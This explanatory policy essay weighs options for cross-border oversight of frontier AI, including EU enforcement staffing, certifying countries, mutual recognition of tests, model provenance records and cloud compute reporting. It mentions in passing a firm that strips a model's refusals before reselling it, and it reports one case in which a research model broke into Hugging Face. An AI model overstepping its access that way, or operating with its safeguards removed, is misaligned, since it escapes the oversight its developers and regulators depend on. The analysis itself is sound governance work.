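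The Chinese developers Alibaba, Baidu and DeepSeek also hadn't signed the EU's voluntary code of practice for general-purpose models by January 2026, according to *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, an encyclopedia entry. Neither had Meta, a US company. Declining to sign isn't a breach, because the European Commission treats the code as one way of showing compliance, and companies can choose another.

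If a developer doesn't appoint a required representative, the authorities must eventually restrict or prohibit its model, according to the lawyer Friedl (2025). European businesses would bear much of the cost of a ban on an open-weight model. Huxiu's *欧盟的“有条件需要”* (2026) reports that the Estonian company Floxy cut its costs by about 92% when it switched to DeepSeek's V3 model. People who wanted to use a banned model for a crime could keep their copies.

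A sceptic can therefore say that the EU has given itself worldwide powers it lacks the staff to use. For now, enforcement will be selective and driven by complaints, according to AI Founders' *EU AI Act má 36 úředníků* (2026). That may be tolerable, since only a few companies build the most capable models. The AI Office has opened channels for complaints, whistleblowers and companies that build on other companies' models.

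More enforcement staff would also cost little compared with the possible fines. Eight think tanks have asked the Commission to employ 160 people on enforcement by 2030, 124 more than it started with. At an assumed €150,000 each, the extra staff would cost €18.6 million a year, while a single maximum fine on a company with €10 billion in revenue would be €300 million. Finding people who can test a leading model and are willing to work for a government may be harder than paying them.

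### One supervisor for a whole developer

After BCCI collapsed, bank supervisors agreed that one authority, usually in the bank's home country, should oversee the whole group. A similar rule for AI would make an authority in A responsible for overseeing everything the developer does, including training on rented chips abroad and using models it never releases. OpenAI's research model would have had a supervisor before it broke into Hugging Face, even though it had no customers.

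The firm in B would still escape, because it has a different owner.

A home supervisor may also be lenient with a company that its government considers a national asset. In the United States, no federal authority currently has the power to act as home supervisor, because the testing scheme is voluntary. Moonshot's supervisor would be in Beijing, and American officials would be unlikely to rely on its assurances.

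Under the banking standards, the host country can step in when home supervision is inadequate. The EU could likewise tell an American developer that either a US authority inspects its internal models or the AI Office does. The developer could agree to inspection by the AI Office without any new American law. But the EU's threat to block the developer's products works only if the EU is prepared to lose them, and it doesn't work on open weights, which anyone can download without the developer's help.

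### Certifying countries

Trager and colleagues (2023), in *International Governance of Civilian AI*, propose an international organisation that would certify countries instead of companies. It would work roughly like this:

1. Member countries agree on minimum standards for overseeing AI.
2. The organisation checks whether each country has adopted the standards and enforces them.
3. Members ban imports of goods whose supply chains include AI from uncertified countries.
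4. Members can also stop exporting specialised chips and other inputs to those countries.

The proposal draws on the international bodies for aviation, shipping and money-laundering controls. National regulators would still inspect the companies, so a developer wouldn't have to reveal its secrets to foreign inspectors.

Certification could affect the firm in B by giving B's government a reason to regulate it. If B had no rules for people who remove safeguards, B could lose its certificate and then its export markets, which would matter far more to B than one small AI firm. No other remedy puts that kind of pressure on a country with light rules.

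It would miss firms that hide from their own government, and some imports would be hard to check. A customs officer can't tell by looking at a car whether an engineer used an uncertified model to design it. The trade ban would have to rely on declarations, which companies would have a reason to falsify.

The proposal also needs the countries that build the models, above all the United States and China. If neither joined, members would have to ban most products made with leading AI or exempt those two countries. Supporters can reply that the international aviation and shipping bodies also depend on powerful states and still set standards that nearly everyone follows. Aviation standards are easier to enforce, however, because an airline can lose its landing rights if its country falls short, whereas a developer in an uncertified country can still post its model's weights online.

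### The call from Finland and Norway

Certification would need an international institution. In September 2026, Finland and Norway led an appeal, *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (President of the Republic of Finland, 2026), for UN members to consider creating one. The body could set standards, make verification possible, and bring states together when AI passes agreed levels of capability. The appeal doesn't propose any powers to punish a country.

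Leaders or ministers from 21 countries and the European Commission had signed the call by 22 September, according to Stanciuc's *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call* (2026). The United States, China, the United Kingdom, France, Japan and India had not. However, the UK's prime minister, Andy Burnham, said that week that he wanted to broker a global agreement during the UK's G20 presidency.

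Britain, France and Japan did sign a separate statement in Paris on 9 November, reproduced in Government.nl's *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026). The table compares the two, and neither is a treaty.

| | September call | Paris Declaration |
|---|---|---|
| Governments | 21 countries and the European Commission | Nine countries, including Britain, France and Japan |
| Companies | None | Nine, including Anthropic, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI |
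| Testing | Mandatory before release, with independent evaluation | A common framework, with developers supporting independent evaluation "where appropriate" |
| Incidents | Shared reports of serious incidents | Common categories and timely sharing of information |
| New institution | UN members should explore creating one | Signatories see value in exploring a "cooperation mechanism" for incidents |

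The Paris signatories went further on some gaps. The developers promised to be able to shut down models under their control, including during training and internal use, and acknowledged the danger of people removing safeguards from open models. But no Chinese developer signed, nor did Google, Meta or xAI.

The US government is the largest obstacle to a binding agreement. According to Uuk, President Trump has called existential risks from AI a "hoax". Virkkunen acknowledged in the autumn that Washington opposes international regulation because it expects such rules to hold back innovation. She replied that sensible regulation creates the trust that innovation needs.

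Democrats won both chambers of Congress in November, and the EU renewed its efforts. Commission President Ursula von der Leyen sees working with the new Congress as an opportunity but expects it to take time. Congress can pass laws for American developers, but the president still negotiates with other countries.

Canada has proposed a Technology Stability Board for AI, and several civil society groups want EU leaders to support it. Without the United States and China, the board couldn't inspect most developers, but it could still test open-weight models after release and share the results with countries that can't afford their own evaluators. This would help C more than it would constrain A.

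### Accepting another country's tests

Under mutual recognition, one country accepts an evaluation that another country's authority has already done. The developer avoids repeating the same tests in every market, and a small country gets results it couldn't produce itself. The Paris signatories agreed to publish the non-sensitive findings of their evaluations in a standard format and to create a public repository. That would make recognition easier, but no government promised to accept another's evaluations.

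An evaluation applies to one version of a model. When the firm in B removes the refusals, A's test results no longer describe the model that customers in C are using. Recognition therefore works well when a model goes directly from A to C, but poorly when it goes through B, unless B's authority tests the altered version.

Recognition also loses some of the safety of several independent tests, and occasional rechecks restore little of it. If each regulator has a 30% chance of missing a danger and a second one rechecks one model in five, the chance of missing it falls only to 25.8%, although the prospect of a recheck may discourage careless work. Regulators would gain more by dividing the tests. If one examined cyberattacks and another biological weapons, each could test its own subject more thoroughly.

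Developers might also choose the most lenient evaluator. This could happen even within the EU, where national authorities run sandboxes in which companies test products under a regulator's supervision. Ahern (2025), in *Operationalising AI Regulatory Sandboxes under the EU AI Act*, warns that differences between sandboxes could lead companies to "play sandbox arbitrage". The EU limits this risk by not presuming that a product complies just because it has been through a sandbox. Governments could limit it further by recognising only evaluations whose methods they have agreed on and can repeat.

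### A record that travels with the model

A provenance record would list who trained a model, which model they started from, what they changed and whether they repeated the safety tests. Each version could have a hash, a short code calculated from the file. Changing a single weight produces a different hash, so a match proves that two files are identical. Hashes can't show that one model descends from another, so anyone who modifies a model would have to add an entry naming the version they started from.

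Officials in C could use the record to trace the subscription service back to the firm in B and the company in A. The record would also help with recalls. If Moonshot found a flaw in Kimi K2.5, users of Composer 2 could learn from the record that their model might have the same flaw.

The two US House committees that investigated Chinese models grouped some of their recommendations under the heading "Know What Is Running", according to the House Homeland Security Committee. The committees compare the problem to Huawei's network equipment. A congressional committee warned about that equipment in 2012, and Congress later funded a $5 billion programme to replace it. Models are harder to find than radios on towers because, as the committees point out, a company can download a model once, adapt it, rename it and build it into other products without disclosing its origin.

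A dishonest modifier can leave the record blank or copy one from another model. Outsiders sometimes catch this, as Fynn did with Composer 2, but Fynn relied on a name left in the software's traffic. The South Korean attacker would very likely not have filed a record, though a law could have required the reseller to keep one.

How governments use the records affects how honestly companies fill them in. A company that could lose government contracts by admitting a model's origin, as it could under the committees' proposed ban, has a reason to hide that origin, and safety officials then lose the information they need. Governments could reduce this problem by letting companies file some entries confidentially with a regulator, but they would then have to refrain from using those entries for bans.

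### Records kept by cloud companies

Cloud companies can see some things that would otherwise be known only if a developer chose to report them. *Governing Through the Cloud* (Heim, Fist and colleagues, 2024) proposes four roles for these companies: securing models against theft, keeping records of large customers, verifying what those customers do, and cutting off those who break the rules. Airlines already do something similar when they keep passenger records, check identities and refuse boarding.

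Cloud companies could probably use billing information and basic data about their hardware to tell whether a customer is training a model or running one, and how much computing power it has used. They would need access to the customer's code and data to tell what data the customer trained on, or whether it tested the model for dangerous abilities.

This remedy best fits the first step in the chain. An authority in A would learn about a large training run while it was happening, even if the developer never released the model. Heim and colleagues would also cover developers that own their data centres, so a company couldn't escape by renting chips to itself.

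A reporting threshold as high as the one in New York's law would almost certainly miss the firm in B, because it would be about 50 million times the computing power the firm needs to remove a model's refusals. A threshold low enough to catch the firm would also catch an enormous number of harmless jobs.

Records would also have to be shared across borders. If a developer rents 700 H100s from each of ten unconnected companies for 90 days, each company supplies about 2.2 × 10^24 FLOP, well below the EU's systemic-risk threshold. The combined total is more than twice the threshold, but only someone with access to all ten companies' records would know.

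When Heim and colleagues wrote, the US government was planning to make cloud companies identify foreign customers and report when those customers trained highly capable models. The plan relied partly on an executive order that President Trump revoked in January 2025. The November 2026 chip rule doesn't replace that plan, because it covers customers' identities but not what they train. The EU relies on developers to notify it themselves. Campaigners have asked EU leaders for the capacity to check developers' claims, including those about compute, and cloud records would be an obvious way to check them.

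Customers may object to having a supplier report on them, and could move to a country whose data centres keep no records. Heim and colleagues accept that their scheme therefore depends on many countries adopting it. The chip rule suggests a way to achieve this. Washington attached conditions to chips that foreign data centres can't easily replace, and it could require records of very large training runs in the same way, for American customers as well as Chinese ones. Foreign governments would be more likely to cooperate if they could see the records too.

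### Conflicting duties and retaliation

As more countries apply their laws abroad, companies will more often face conflicting demands from two governments. If the US government repeated its June 2026 order against Anthropic today, a European official who demanded access to test the covered models would be asking Anthropic to break American law.

Chinese developers face a similar conflict. Huxiu argues that a developer that accepts EU rules to win European customers may run into Chinese limits on sending advanced weights abroad, while one that stays away faces higher compliance costs and has no say in the rules. Governments could avoid some of these conflicts by asking for less access to models. China's draft export list doesn't cover API access, so EU officials could test a closed Chinese model through an API without receiving its weights.

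A government that punishes a foreign developer also risks losing access to technology it needs. At the G7 summit in June, President Macron warned American officials and executives about a country that could switch off AI models overnight. The June order showed how quickly access could end, though it wasn't retaliation against Europe.

According to the New York Times interviews that Uuk summarises, von der Leyen and her commissioners hadn't decided whether to strengthen AI regulation, partly because doing so could hurt the EU economically and geopolitically if other countries didn't follow. Fear of retaliation can thus weaken a rule before anyone retaliates. A large group of countries acting together would be harder to punish, which is a practical argument for the Finnish and Norwegian approach even without American support.

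### Small developers and national choice

Compliance costs burden small companies most. If a full safety evaluation costs €50,000, it adds 0.01% to the costs of a developer that spends €500 million on a model. The firm in Leeds spent a few thousand pounds on fine-tuning, so the evaluation would cost many times as much as the modification. The same would be true for a university that taught a model Icelandic.

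Exempting all small modifiers would protect the university but would also exempt the Leeds firm. The EU's lighter rules for open-source developers have a similar drawback. European officials told CSIS in 2025, for its article *DeepSeek*, that DeepSeek's success might encourage companies to cut corners on safety to release similar small models quickly. A better compromise would be to ask small modifiers for a short record and require a full evaluation only if they weaken a capable model's safeguards and offer the result to others.

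The remedies also take different choices away from governments. Certification stops a country from setting rules below the common minimum but leaves it free to be stricter. Mutual recognition can keep a country from being stricter, because once it has agreed to accept another country's evaluation, it may have to admit a model that its own officials would have refused.

A government with no AI industry might reasonably resent a certificate that richer countries designed and that ties up its scarce officials. The September signatories, who include Kenya and South Africa, asked for every region to have access to scientific expertise and trusted evaluation. If richer countries paid for that, certification would be easier to accept. Countries without such help now have little choice over foreign models because they can't find out what the models can do.
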